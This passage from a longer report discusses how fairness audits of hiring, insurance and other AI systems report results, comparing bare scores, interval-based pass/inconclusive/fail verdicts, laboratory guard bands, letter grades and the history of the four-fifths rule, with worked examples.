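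### A number without a bar

The most obvious objection to publishing scores alone is that no one has to act on a score that has no passing threshold. An employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.33 every year and keep using the tool. An applicant who dislikes the number can only apply elsewhere or ask for another selection process, which the employer does not have to provide.

The best reply is that other laws set the bar. Local Law 144 leaves candidates free to sue, and the city refers discrimination complaints to its Commission on Human Rights. Rejected applicants rarely have access to an employer's selection rates, so a published audit can give them evidence they could not easily get elsewhere. Employers' behaviour supports this, since a company would have little reason to pay for an audit and then hide it if the numbers had no consequences. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine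 for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more.

This reply depends on employers publishing their audits, which most have so far been able to avoid. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep all of them, including old ones, on one public page. Employers could then no longer quietly replace or remove a report, but they could still decide that the law doesn't cover their tool. The city would therefore also need to define which tools are covered in a way that an inspector could check.

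The reply also depends on the other laws staying as they are. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order by President Trump put the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule under scrutiny, and that the effects on federal policy are unclear. If federal agencies stop acting on low impact ratios, New York's published numbers will have less effect. A minimum ratio in the city's own law would depend less on federal enforcement.

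## The case for a third verdict, inconclusive

An auditor who has data on only 200 applicants from one group often can't tell whether a hiring tool meets the four-fifths threshold. If she writes "pass" or "fail", readers will think she has shown more than she has. She could publish the ratio alone, but then every reader has to work out how much the small sample matters, and most won't. People who favour a third verdict want her to write "inconclusive", and to keep "pass" and "fail" for cases where she has enough data to decide.

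The usual way to do this is the interval rule. The auditor sets the tolerance before she sees the data, computes a confidence interval around the score, and compares the two:

- Pass: the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- Fail: the whole interval lies outside it.
- Inconclusive: the interval crosses the limit.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) build an audit procedure for insurers and lenders around this rule. They call the third verdict "Insufficient Information" and state that it does not count as a pass.

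### A hiring tool with too few applicants

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 52 of 200 from group B. The selection rates (30% and 26%) and the impact ratio (0.87) are the same as in the earlier example, but group B is now much smaller.

The auditor does the calculation on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio and its inverse are equally far from zero. If the tolerance applies in both directions, group B's rate divided by group A's must lie between 0.80 and 1/0.80, or 1.25. In natural logarithms, these limits are −0.223 and 0.223, and the tool's ratio is −0.143.

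She then needs the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the variance of one person's outcome as p(1 − p), where p is the group's selection rate. From this it follows that each group adds (1 − p) divided by the number of people selected to the variance of the log ratio:

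standard error = √(0.70/300 + 0.74/52) = √(0.0023 + 0.0142) = 0.129

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction:

−0.143 ± 1.645 × 0.129 = −0.355 to 0.069

Converted back into ratios, the interval runs from 0.70 to 1.07. It crosses 0.80, so the verdict is inconclusive.

With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.041. The interval on the log scale is then −0.210 to −0.076, or 0.81 to 0.93 as a ratio, and the tool passes. Two simpler rules give different answers:

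| | 1,200 applicants | 12,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 300 of 1,000 | 3,000 of 10,000 |
| Selected from group B | 52 of 200 | 520 of 2,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90% interval | 0.70 to 1.07 | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Bare threshold of 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| Significance test | No difference found (z = 1.13) | Difference flagged (z = 3.59) |
| Interval rule | Inconclusive | Pass |

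The tool passes the bare threshold in both columns, although only the larger sample supports a pass. The significance test clears the tool on the smaller sample and flags it on the larger one, which is large enough to show that the tool meets the threshold. The two groups probably do have different selection rates, so the flag isn't a mistake. But the regulator wanted to know whether the difference was within tolerance, which the test doesn't measure.

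The interval rule can also prevent a fail that a company may not deserve. Morla and colleagues measured a failing ratio of 0.774 for Anthropic's Sonnet model, but from only 48 decisions per group. If those decisions were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 0.58 to 1.04, and the verdict would be inconclusive because that range includes 0.80. PwC's lowest ratio, 0.81, would pass because its whole interval lies above 0.80.

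### The test behind a pass

A pass under the interval rule is the result of an equivalence test. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the system passes only if the data contradict this. The method comes from drug regulation, where a company that sells a copy of an existing drug has to show that the copy behaves like the original, and a small trial that finds no difference is not enough to show this.

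The auditor runs the test once for each end of the band. For the hiring tool with 1,200 applicants, she starts by presuming that the true ratio is 0.80 or lower. She measures how far the result is from that limit, in standard errors:

(−0.143 + 0.223) / 0.129 = 0.62

She needs at least 1.645 standard errors to reject the presumption, so the tool doesn't pass. She can reject the opposite presumption, that the true ratio is 1.25 or higher, because the result is 2.8 standard errors below that limit, but a pass requires rejecting both. With 12,000 applicants, the result would be 1.97 standard errors above the lower limit and the tool would pass.

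This is also why the rule uses a 90% interval instead of the more familiar 95%. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, which matches two tests that each carry a 5% risk of error. A tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 will pass about 5% of the time at most, compared with about half the time under a threshold alone. An auditor who wants more assurance can use a 95% interval. In the larger sample, the lower end of that interval would be 0.8002, so the tool would still narrowly pass.

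### How much data a pass takes

Huang and Hooker give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs:

n ≥ n₀ σ² (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (Δ − d)²

Here n₀ is the size of a pilot sample and σ² is the variance of the estimate in it. Δ is the result the auditor expects and d is the limit. The two z values are 1.645 for a 5% risk of a wrongful pass and 0.84 for an 80% chance that a tool which deserves to pass will do so. If she treats the 1,200 applicants as the pilot and expects a true ratio of 0.87, the formula gives:

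n ≥ 1,200 × 0.0166 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (0.223 − 0.143)² ≈ 19,200

Even 12,000 applicants are too few to rely on, because a tool with a true ratio of 0.87 would pass only about 63% of the time with that many. The distance from the limit matters most because the formula squares it. If the true ratio were 0.83, the auditor would need more than 90,000 applicants.

Most of the variance, 0.0142 of 0.0166, comes from the small group, Group B, which has 200 applicants. Singh and colleagues show that an auditor needs the fewest people when she samples each group in proportion to how much its outcomes vary, which here means nearly equal groups. With equal groups she would need about 10,000 applicants, roughly half as many. She can set the group sizes if she can send test profiles to the tool, but not if she has to use the real applicants, because she doesn't control how many come from each group.

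All this is hard on small employers. A tool that selected 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A would pass only if it selected 59, 60 or 61 of 200 applicants from group B. A tool that treated the two groups alike would pass about one time in five. An auditor worried only about harm to group B could drop the upper limit, so that any number from 59 upwards would pass. Even then, a fair tool would often get an inconclusive verdict, and its owner might have to wait years for enough applicants to prove that it was fair.

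### Guard bands in measurement laboratories

Testing and calibration laboratories have long dealt with this problem. Their main standard, ISO/IEC 17025, is the basis for accrediting laboratories internationally, according to UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023). The standard requires a laboratory that reports a pass or a fail to define its decision rule, agree it with the customer and identify it in the report. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of accreditation bodies, explain that the laboratory and customer should agree the rule before any measurement, because the same measurement can pass under one rule and fail under another.

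Under the simplest rule, a laboratory accepts any item whose measured value meets the limit. According to ILAC, an item measured exactly at the limit then has up to a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. To reduce this risk, the laboratory can require measurements to clear the limit by a margin, called a guard band, which usually grows with the measurement's uncertainty.

Moving the limit, as the laboratory does, takes almost the same calculation as the interval rule, in which the auditor draws an interval around the score. ILAC lists a guard band of 0.83 times the "expanded uncertainty" as enough to keep the chance of a wrongful acceptance below 5%. The expanded uncertainty is about two standard errors, so the guard band is about 1.66 standard errors, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 on each side of the score. In the hiring example, group B would need a measured ratio of about 0.86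 to clear a limit of 0.80 if there were 12,000 applicants, and about 0.98 if there were 1,200.

The interpretation differs slightly in JCGM (2012), a guide from the international committee for measurement standards, which calculates the probability that a particular item meets its limit, given the measurement. A confidence interval does not provide this probability. But JCGM also concludes that when an interval crosses the limit, conformity "cannot be decided" without more information about the measurement.

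If a laboratory uses a guard band but allows only two verdicts, it fails doubtful items. JCGM gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. An inspection with a guard band accepts 84, of which 83 are good, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. A factory can tolerate throwing away seven good resistors, but a vendor whose hiring tool wrongly fails could lose its customers, so the case for a third verdict is stronger in an AI audit.

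Some laboratories use four verdicts. Under one of the rules ILAC describes, a measurement that meets the limit but falls inside the guard band gets a "conditional pass", and one that misses the limit by less than the guard band gets a "conditional fail". The hiring tool with 1,200 applicants would get a conditional pass. A conditional verdict shows which side of the threshold the score fell on, which "inconclusive" doesn't. But a vendor could put "conditional pass" in its marketing, and many customers would probably remember only "pass".

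### Thirty-four car insurers

Huang and Hooker tried their procedure on car insurance prices in Illinois, using data the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data contain the annual premium that each of 34 insurers quoted for the same driver in up to 923 zip codes. She is a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, and she drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half the residents were not white. The average premium there was $482, about 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere, while the average cost of claims was only about 12% higher.

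For each insurer, the study estimated how much more the driver would pay in a majority-minority zip code than in a zip code that was not majority-minority but had the same claims cost, after adjusting for whether the zip code was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to meet two margins. The ratio of the two prices had to be between 0.80 and 1.25, and the gap between them had to be less than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51.

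All 34 failed. The premiums in majority-minority zip codes were 9% to 43% higher, or $34 to $158 a year. The published intervals show that the two margins, taken separately, would have led to very different verdicts:

| | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Price gap under 5% | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, charged about $34 more. Its interval runs from roughly $28 to $39, which is well inside the ratio margin and well outside the price margin, so more data wouldn't change either result. Its overall verdict depends on which margins the regulator adopts, and the interval rule doesn't determine those.

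The third verdict separates the eight inconclusive results on the ratio margin from the 17 whose intervals were wholly inside it. A bare threshold of 1.25 would have passed all 25, because the eight had measured ratios just under 1.25. State Farm's two companies, for example, had a measured ratio of 1.248, with intervals from about 1.23 to 1.27.

The study is better evidence about the method than about the insurers. It uses one imaginary driver and average claims costs from 2012 to 2014, but no data on each insurer's own claims. The insurance industry argued at the time that those averages were a poor guide to any one company's risks. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any company.

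### When the interval itself is wrong

The interval rule depends on an accurate standard error, and Huang and Hooker argue that audits of pricing algorithms usually get it wrong. The textbook formula for a regression's standard error assumes that each price contains random noise. A pricing algorithm's quotes contain none, since the same driver in the same place always gets the same quote. The apparent noise is the part of the pricing formula that the auditor's simpler model fails to capture, and it may well be larger in minority areas.

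Correcting the formula made the standard errors for the price gaps anywhere from 31% smaller to 78% larger. This didn't change any verdict, because every gap was far outside the price margin.

The correction mattered much more for a second test, which looks for proxy discrimination, where a variable that looks neutral, such as an area's average claims cost, stands in for race. The auditor estimates the effect of claims cost on price without the zip code's racial make-up in the model, then with it. If the effect changes a lot, claims cost was probably standing in for race in the first model.

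Auditors commonly test whether the change could be due to chance by treating the two estimates as independent and adding their variances. But both estimates come from the same prices, so their errors mostly move together and cancel when the auditor subtracts one from the other. Accounting for this reduced the standard error of the change by 92% on average. At Farmers Automobile, the effect of claims cost changed by 22%, which was 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.59 under the corrected one. Across the 34 insurers, no changes were significant under the usual formula and 34 were under the corrected one.

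The study flagged an insurer only if the change was also larger than 10%, a threshold the researchers chose, and 16 insurers met both conditions. The researchers did not follow their own advice about intervals when they applied this threshold. They flagged Geico Indemnity, which changed by 10.2%, but not First Liberty, which changed by 9.5%. A rough 90% interval for Geico Indemnity runs from about 8% to 13%. Because that range includes 10%, the verdict on the size of the change would have been inconclusive under the interval rule.

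### Who has to prove what

An equivalence test requires the company to show that its gap is within tolerance. Much of the research on fairness audits instead presumes that the gap is within tolerance. Singh and colleagues declare a model unfair only if the data contradict this presumption. They consider this suitable for external audits, because a rejection then means that the model is unfair, and suggest that a company auditing itself might presume that the gap exceeds tolerance, so that a rejection would let it conclude that its model is fair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also presumes compliance, with a tolerance that can have both an upper and a lower limit.

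Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop a test of this kind that can only certify violations. It calculates a lower bound, the smallest gap that is reasonably consistent with the data. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor certifies a violation. Otherwise, she has shown neither a violation nor compliance.

They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among 2,174 Black and white defendants whom the tool had rated as higher risk, the share who reoffended was higher for Black defendants, by at least 2.51 percentage points according to the 90% lower bound. This certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. With a tolerance of 3 points, an auditor who reported a "pass" would be claiming something they had not tested, since the true gap might still be 2.6 points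 or 6.

The hiring example shows how far apart the two presumptions are. Group A's rate is still 30%, and the tool selects some number of group B's 200 applicants:

| Selected from group B | Measured ratio | Presume compliance | Presume violation | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.62 | Violation | Not shown to comply | Fail |
| 38 | 0.63 | No violation shown | Not shown to comply | Inconclusive |
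| 58 | 0.97 | No violation shown | Not shown to comply | Inconclusive |
| 59 | 0.98 | No violation shown | Complies | Pass |

A company can keep using a tool with a measured ratio of 0.63 if the law presumes compliance, but it can't get approval for a tool with a ratio of 0.97 if the law presumes a violation. The interval rule amounts to testing both presumptions, and the verdict is "inconclusive" when the data reject neither.

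The fairer presumption depends on the verdict's consequences. JCGM describes police who measure speed with a radar that has 2% uncertainty. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. Most people would accept that the police should carry the burden of proof before they punish a driver. It seems just as reasonable to put the burden on a company that wants permission to use a new system on millions of people. Huang and Hooker add that the company controls the system, so it can usually produce the evidence more easily than the regulator can.

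A presumption of compliance also rewards companies for having little data. In a 2023 draft, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed that a life insurer would pass if its prices showed no statistically significant racial difference. Only insurers with a significant difference would go on to a second test, which compared it with a 5% margin. An insurer with few customers could pass the first test despite a large difference, while a large insurer with a trivial difference would need the second test to pass.

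Tang and colleagues simulated an audit of 1,000 people split into 26 groups, where every group had a true gap of 0.45 against a tolerance of 0.25. With fewer than 40 people per group, the certification test caught only 12% of the violations. Their more sensitive test, meant for early warnings, caught 46% but raised more false alarms. When every group's gap was exactly at the tolerance, so that none was in violation, it flagged at least one group in 90% of the simulated audits, compared with 5% for the certification test. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against treating an alert from the sensitive test as a certified violation.

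### Verdicts that depend on the computer

An interval normally covers only sampling error, not the effect of how a computer runs the model. Zhang and Chu (2026) studied that effect in *Same Model, Different People*. They kept each model, its data and its thresholds the same and changed the numerical precision of the calculations, as companies often do to save money. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

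Changing only the arithmetic, while leaving the stored model untouched, changed none of the verdicts chosen in advance for testing. Cheaper configurations of the kind companies use in practice changed some of them. In one case, a large language model classified 54% of people as employed, up from 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 points to 4.2. The tolerance was 5 points, so the verdict changed from fail to pass.

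All the reversals were among verdicts that the interval rule would have called inconclusive:

| | Interval contained the threshold | Interval did not |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model and two simpler types of model | 6 of 17 verdicts changed | 0 of 43 |
| Larger language model | 2 of 5 verdicts changed | 0 of 15 |

This is good evidence for a third verdict, although it rests on only eight reversals. Zhang and Chu noticed the pattern in the first row after seeing the results, but they fixed the rule for the second row in advance. Both reversals in that row came from the same audit.

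The interval helped here because the changes were small, and a small change can only reverse a verdict that was close to the threshold. It does not protect against a large error. Eightfold's Matching Model would easily pass the interval rule, whatever the missing data on race might have shown.

### Different kinds of inconclusive

An auditor may be unable to pass or fail a system because the sample is too small, or because the company wouldn't give her the data. The remedies are different, so the report should state the reason. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI systems that do research, labels every inconclusive verdict either "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty".

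The difference matters because a company has some control over what the auditor can see. *Operational Identity* (2026), on checking whether software follows its declared rules for treating two things as the same, warns that privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions often prevent a verdict. It treats a system the auditor couldn't examine as unaudited. If a report counted such systems as passes, a company could do better by refusing access than by allowing it.

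Statistical uncertainty can also be hard to remove. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that an auditor who keeps querying a system until the evidence is clear rarely reaches a wrong verdict, but often reaches no verdict when the gap is close to the tolerance. If the true ratio is 0.801, no practical sample will be large enough to distinguish it from 0.80.

After an inconclusive verdict, someone still has to decide whether the company may use the system in the meantime. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* allow for inconclusive results but give no rules for what to do next. Huang and Hooker want the auditor to collect more data or follow an escalation procedure she wrote before the audit. For a hiring tool, that procedure might let the employer keep using it for another six months while the auditor collects more applications, with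 a second inconclusive result counting as a fail.

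## The case for grades and colour bands

A verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a gross failure, and many readers can't interpret a ratio on its own. People who favour grades would instead use four or five ordered levels, like the letters on a fridge's energy label. These levels keep some of the detail and are still easy to read.

A middle level also gives people time to act. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line" short of the "red line" of extreme risk, so developers start stricter testing before a model becomes dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the idea to risks such as cyberattacks and self-replication, and ties each colour to an action. Developers can deploy green models routinely, must add safeguards to yellow models and control their deployment, and must suspend development or deployment of red models. None of the models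 in that study crossed a red line, so a pass or fail report would have given them all the same result.

A yellow result means that a model came close to the limit, while an inconclusive verdict means that the auditor can't tell which side of the limit the model is on. If a report used yellow for both, readers wouldn't know whether the problem was the system or the evidence.

### From algo-scores to the Eticas leaflet

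*Proposal for Algo-scores* (2024) suggests a letter label for AI systems. Gemma Galdon Clavell, of the auditing company Eticas, wrote it for an expert programme run by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The EDPB notes in *AI Auditing* that the views are not necessarily its own.

She considered two existing labels. Nutri-Score, the coloured letter on many European food packages, subtracts points for good ingredients, such as fibre, from points for bad ones, such as sugar. She rejected this method because a company could use good practices to make up for bad ones. She preferred the EU's energy label, but it relies on an agreed unit of electricity consumption, and AI has no equivalent. She instead proposed grading companies on the tasks and documents they had completed, such as appointing a data protection officer or running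 regular bias audits. Companies could earn up to three plus signs for extra effort, such as having an independent auditor verify the information.

Completed tasks are easy to check, but a company could earn credit for running a bias audit whatever the audit found. The AI Audit Leaflet, which Eticas was still drafting in May 2026, also grades the findings. The leaflet gives separate grades for fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance, from A ("no significant issues") to E ("systemic failure"). Eticas names the EDPB's *Proposal for AI leaflets* (2024), a companion paper by Galdon Clavell, as background for the leaflet.

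### How test results become a letter

The auditor first gives every check a severity: 0 or 1 if the result clears the threshold by more than the margin, 2 or 3 if it falls within the margin, and 4 or 5 if it misses by more than the margin. For checks with no natural score, the auditor counts how many of the required documents exist, or judges whether the incident response plan is good enough, and rates the result on the same scale.

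A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so Eticas has auditors repeat chatbot tests and record the worst run. This prevents one lucky run from hiding a recurring fault, but more runs tend to produce worse grades. If a model fails badly in 5% of runs, an auditor has a 5% chance of seeing the failure in one run and a 40% chance of seeing it in ten. Eticas sets a minimum number of runs and requires the audit report to state how many there were, but two grades are comparable only if the auditors chose similar numbers.

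The auditor then works down a list of rules and stops at the first one that fits:

| Grade | Severities of the checks |
|---|---|
| E | Any 5, and at least half are 3 or higher |
| D | Any 5, or at least half are 4 or higher |
| C | Any 4, or at least half are 3 or higher |
| A | None above 2, and fewer than half are 2 or higher |
| B | Everything else |

Suppose an auditor runs four fairness checks on each of two hiring tools. Both tools get a severity of 1 on three of the checks. The fourth is the impact ratio, with a threshold of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05. The first tool scores 0.76, which misses the threshold but falls within the margin, so the auditor gives it a 3. The second scores 0.74, which is outside the margin, so it gets at least a 4.

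| Impact ratio | Severities | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | B |
| 0.74 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | C |
| 0.74, if the auditor gives it a 5 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | D |

A difference of 0.02 therefore lowers the second tool by one or two grades. The first tool gets a B, or "minor issues", even though it misses the four-fifths threshold, so an employer would be mistaken to treat a B as a pass. Eticas plans stricter thresholds for high-stakes uses, including hiring, which might prevent this, but the draft does not yet specify them.

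### One bad result among many good ones

Severities of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, and so do four severities of 2. A grade based on the average would treat one severe failure and four minor concerns as equally serious. The Eticas rules give the first set a D and the second a B.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows the same problem with published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The test measured how often the model revealed an email address that someone had entered earlier. It never did so when simply asked. When the prompt included one example of a model revealing such an address, GPT-4 did so 51% of the time, and with three examples, 84%. The average of 45% would hide how quickly the rate rose as examples were added. The taxonomy converts the three results to severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst one sets the grade, an E. The label "SYSTEMIC"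 shows that the 5 was not an isolated result.

Averages return at a later step in the leaflet, however. For tools that make decisions about people, Eticas grades the training data, the evaluation of the model and its use in production separately. It then averages the three grades and rounds towards the worse one. A floor rule adds that a tool with a D or E at any stage can't get better than a C overall. Counting A as 1 and E as 5, the rules work like this:

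| Training data | Evaluation | Production | Average | Grade without the floor | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | D | 2.0 | B | C |
| A | B | D | 2.3 | C | C |
| A | A | E | 2.3 | C | C |

In the first row, the average hides a critical problem in production, and the floor rule only partly corrects the grade. The floor changes the result only when the three grades are two As and a D, in any order. In the last row, a tool with a systemic failure in production, where it affects real applicants, still gets a C, or "moderate issues". A stricter floor could cap the final grade at one letter above the worst stage's grade, which would give this tool a D.

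The leaflet prints the stage grades beside the final one, so readers can see where a problem arose. Eticas has published a fictional example with a final grade of C for fairness, alongside a B for training data, a C for evaluation and a D for production. A chart shows the ratio between groups falling from 0.92 to 0.85 to 0.78 over the same stages.

### Ninety results and one risk label

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the bands PASS, INVESTIGATE and FAIL. Most of the team works for the Indian arm of the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They had language models write CVs for 100 fictional candidates and add details such as a North African name, an older age or a disability, while keeping the qualifications the same. A ranking model compared the CVs with five jobs, and the team measured how much the added details changed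 the results.

Nine measures applied to ten versions of the CVs (one neutral and nine altered) gave 90 results: 86 PASS, four INVESTIGATE and no FAIL. Seven of the passes compare the neutral version with itself and could not have failed, which makes the record slightly less impressive. One of the four INVESTIGATE results also concerns the neutral version and reflects how well the model ranks candidates in general, not bias.

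The middle band is lenient on one important measure. The team's impact ratio is based on how many of the original top ten candidates stay on the shortlist after the details change. A ratio of at least 0.80 is a PASS, and one below 0.70 is a FAIL. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore get INVESTIGATE despite missing the four-fifths threshold, even if the sample were large enough to put the result beyond doubt.

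The report then combines all the results into one risk score:

risk score = (3 × number of FAILs + number of INVESTIGATEs) / (3 × number of results)

The score here is 4/270, or 1.5%, which counts as LOW RISK. The label changes to MEDIUM RISK at 15%. If all nine altered versions had failed on the impact ratio and everything else had passed, the score would have been 27/270, or 10%, still LOW RISK. A floor rule, under which any FAIL on the impact ratio rules out the lowest risk label, would prevent this.

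### One threshold for lawyers, another for executives

Yashwant and colleagues also allow two sets of thresholds. In the strict tier, which they use for publication, an average change of up to 2% in candidates' matching scores is a PASS. In the relaxed tier, for executives and other internal readers who look only at the colour, the limit could be 4%. Their reason is that a company's top lawyer should not see a red flag over a 1.2% change that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a 1.2% change already passes the strict tier. The relaxed tier only affects changes between 2% and 4%, which it moves from INVESTIGATE to PASS.

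The team warns against "threshold-shopping", or adjusting thresholds after seeing the results to get the desired colours. To prevent it, they require auditors to set both tiers before computing any results, label both as policy choices and always present them together. They also want every result to come from a single fixed set-up, so nobody can repeat the experiment until it passes. They report their own results only under the strict tier.

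These safeguards stop an auditor from inventing a third threshold of 5% when a result comes in at 4.5%, but they do less to stop a company from choosing between the two existing thresholds. An executive can copy the green badge onto a slide and leave out the strict result, and customers who see the slide won't know it existed. If a company can quote whichever tier it likes, only the looser one constrains it. The arrangement also gives the more lenient colour to the readers least able to check it.

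Eticas also varies its thresholds, but according to how people will use the system. The auditor must declare before the audit whether the use is high-stakes, general or low-risk, and print this on the leaflet. This makes sense because a mistake by a hiring tool usually does more harm than a mistake by an internal search tool. The harm to an applicant does not depend on who reads the audit report. A company that worries about alarming its executives could show them the strict result with a sentence explaining how small the change is.

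Fixing the thresholds still leaves open which groups and fairness measures to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone can make an unfair algorithm look fair by reporting only the ones on which it does well. An auditor who wants to rule this out has to fix the groups and measures in advance too.

### More cut-offs to defend

A pass or fail verdict needs one threshold, while a scale from A to E needs four. Each Eticas grade also depends on boundaries between severity levels, and these differ by type of failure. A model that reveals personal data from its training gets a severity of 5 if it does so in 30% of tests. For data that a user entered, the threshold is 60%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that revealing training data is worse because users don't know the model holds it. This is a sensible reason for different thresholds, but it doesn't explain the choice of 30% and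 60%. They call these figures a first attempt. Eticas, which sells audits, keeps most of its other boundaries private, so a company that disputes its grade can't check them.

Supporters of grades can reply that each boundary matters less than a pass mark does. A tool that drops from B to C can still operate, so an error of one grade does less damage than a wrong fail. This holds as long as no single boundary carries a large consequence. If a city bought only tools with a B or better, the line between B and C would become a pass mark. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has five grades from Poor to Excellent, but its overall grade is meant to help non-technical users make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system.

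Grades don't remove sampling error either. If the only fairness check were the impact ratio of 0.87 from 500 applicants per group, and the margin were 0.05, the interval of 0.71 to 1.06 would cover every Eticas grade from A to D. *AILuminate* acknowledges that uncertainty in one of its results can also span several grades. An auditor could print the range of grades or base the grade on the worse end of the interval. Either would be less misleading than an A alone, though the second, like the interval rule, would penalise small companies.

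### Unlike risks in one letter

A single letter can also combine largely unrelated things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies' safety practices, mostly from public information. A panel of experts marks six areas, and the overall grade comes from the average. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its plans to prevent existential risks. Someone worried about those risks would learn little from the C+, and openness about a danger does not make up for having no good plan to prevent it.

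The index also shows that a grade boundary can cause confusion. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The results table gives it a C, but the text beneath gives it a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so whether its grade appears to have dropped depends on which of the two a reader looks at.

The Eticas leaflet avoids part of this problem by giving no overall letter, so it shows both grades for a tool that gets an A for governance and a D for fairness. For language models, Eticas also prints some measurements beside the grades, such as a factual accuracy of 94%. But a leaflet for a hiring tool can contain five main grades and 15 stage grades, so a manager comparing three vendors would have to read 60 letters and may well average them herself.

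## Where thresholds come from and whether they fit another population

Every pass mark and grade boundary is a number somebody chose. The best-known one in fairness audits, 0.80, comes from guidance on hiring tests that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Auditors and software companies have since applied it to decisions and measures that the guidance does not cover, and in 2026 the federal government began to abandon it.

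### The four-fifths rule as written

The four-fifths rule is one paragraph of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the law firm NT Lakis, four federal agencies adopted the guidelines, including the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination laws. The agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence. The paragraph gives no reason for choosing four-fifths over, say, three-quarters.

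Much of the paragraph consists of exceptions. A ratio below 0.80 may not count against an employer if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual mix of applicants. The first exception could well apply to the tool in New York's sample table that selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789.

A ratio above 0.80 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. The earlier tool with 12,000 applicants had a ratio of 0.87 and a statistically significant difference of four percentage points, so an agency could object if it thought a gap of that size mattered in practice.

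When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar uses of the same test elsewhere. This is close to an inconclusive verdict with next steps. If an employer failed to keep the required records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

### How a rule of thumb became a test in software

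In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula, which many programmers now call "disparate impact". American lawyers already used that term for a body of law, and for a court's finding that someone has broken it. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace what the formula changed:

| | 1978 guidelines | Formula |
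|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment decisions under certain federal laws | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Comparison group | The group with the highest selection rate | The majority group |
| Meaning of a low ratio | Evidence for an agency to consider | Disparate impact, by definition |
| Exceptions | Small samples, unusual applicant pools and others | None |

Changing the comparison group can by itself reverse a verdict. Suppose most applicants are White, and a tool selects 40% of White applicants, 60% of Asian applicants and 36% of Black applicants. Under the guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 36/60, or 0.60. Under the formula, it is 36/40, or 0.90.

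A court needs much more than a ratio. The person suing must first show a disparity using a suitable statistical test and comparison population. In a case about firefighters in Brooklyn, the parties might dispute whether to compare them with the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. If the person suing shows a disparity, the parties then argue about business need and less discriminatory alternatives. Watkins and colleagues say that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, which they describe as a tool for regulators with limited resources.

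Six of seven software toolkits for measuring fairness reviewed in early 2022 suggested a threshold of 80%. In one of them, Aequitas, an audit "will pass" if ratios fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Aequitas applied those limits to measures such as the false positive rate, which the 1978 four-fifths rule does not mention. Pymetrics, the vendor of the hiring games, described four-fifths in its toolkit as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and one data scientist who couldn't find one there used the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

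Watkins and colleagues are right about the law, and the toolkits may have changed since 2022. But the data scientist's search suggests that people will keep using the 0.80 threshold even if one toolkit removes it. Someone who has to decide whether a model is acceptable will look for a threshold, and 0.80 is easy to find.

### The federal government withdraws its support

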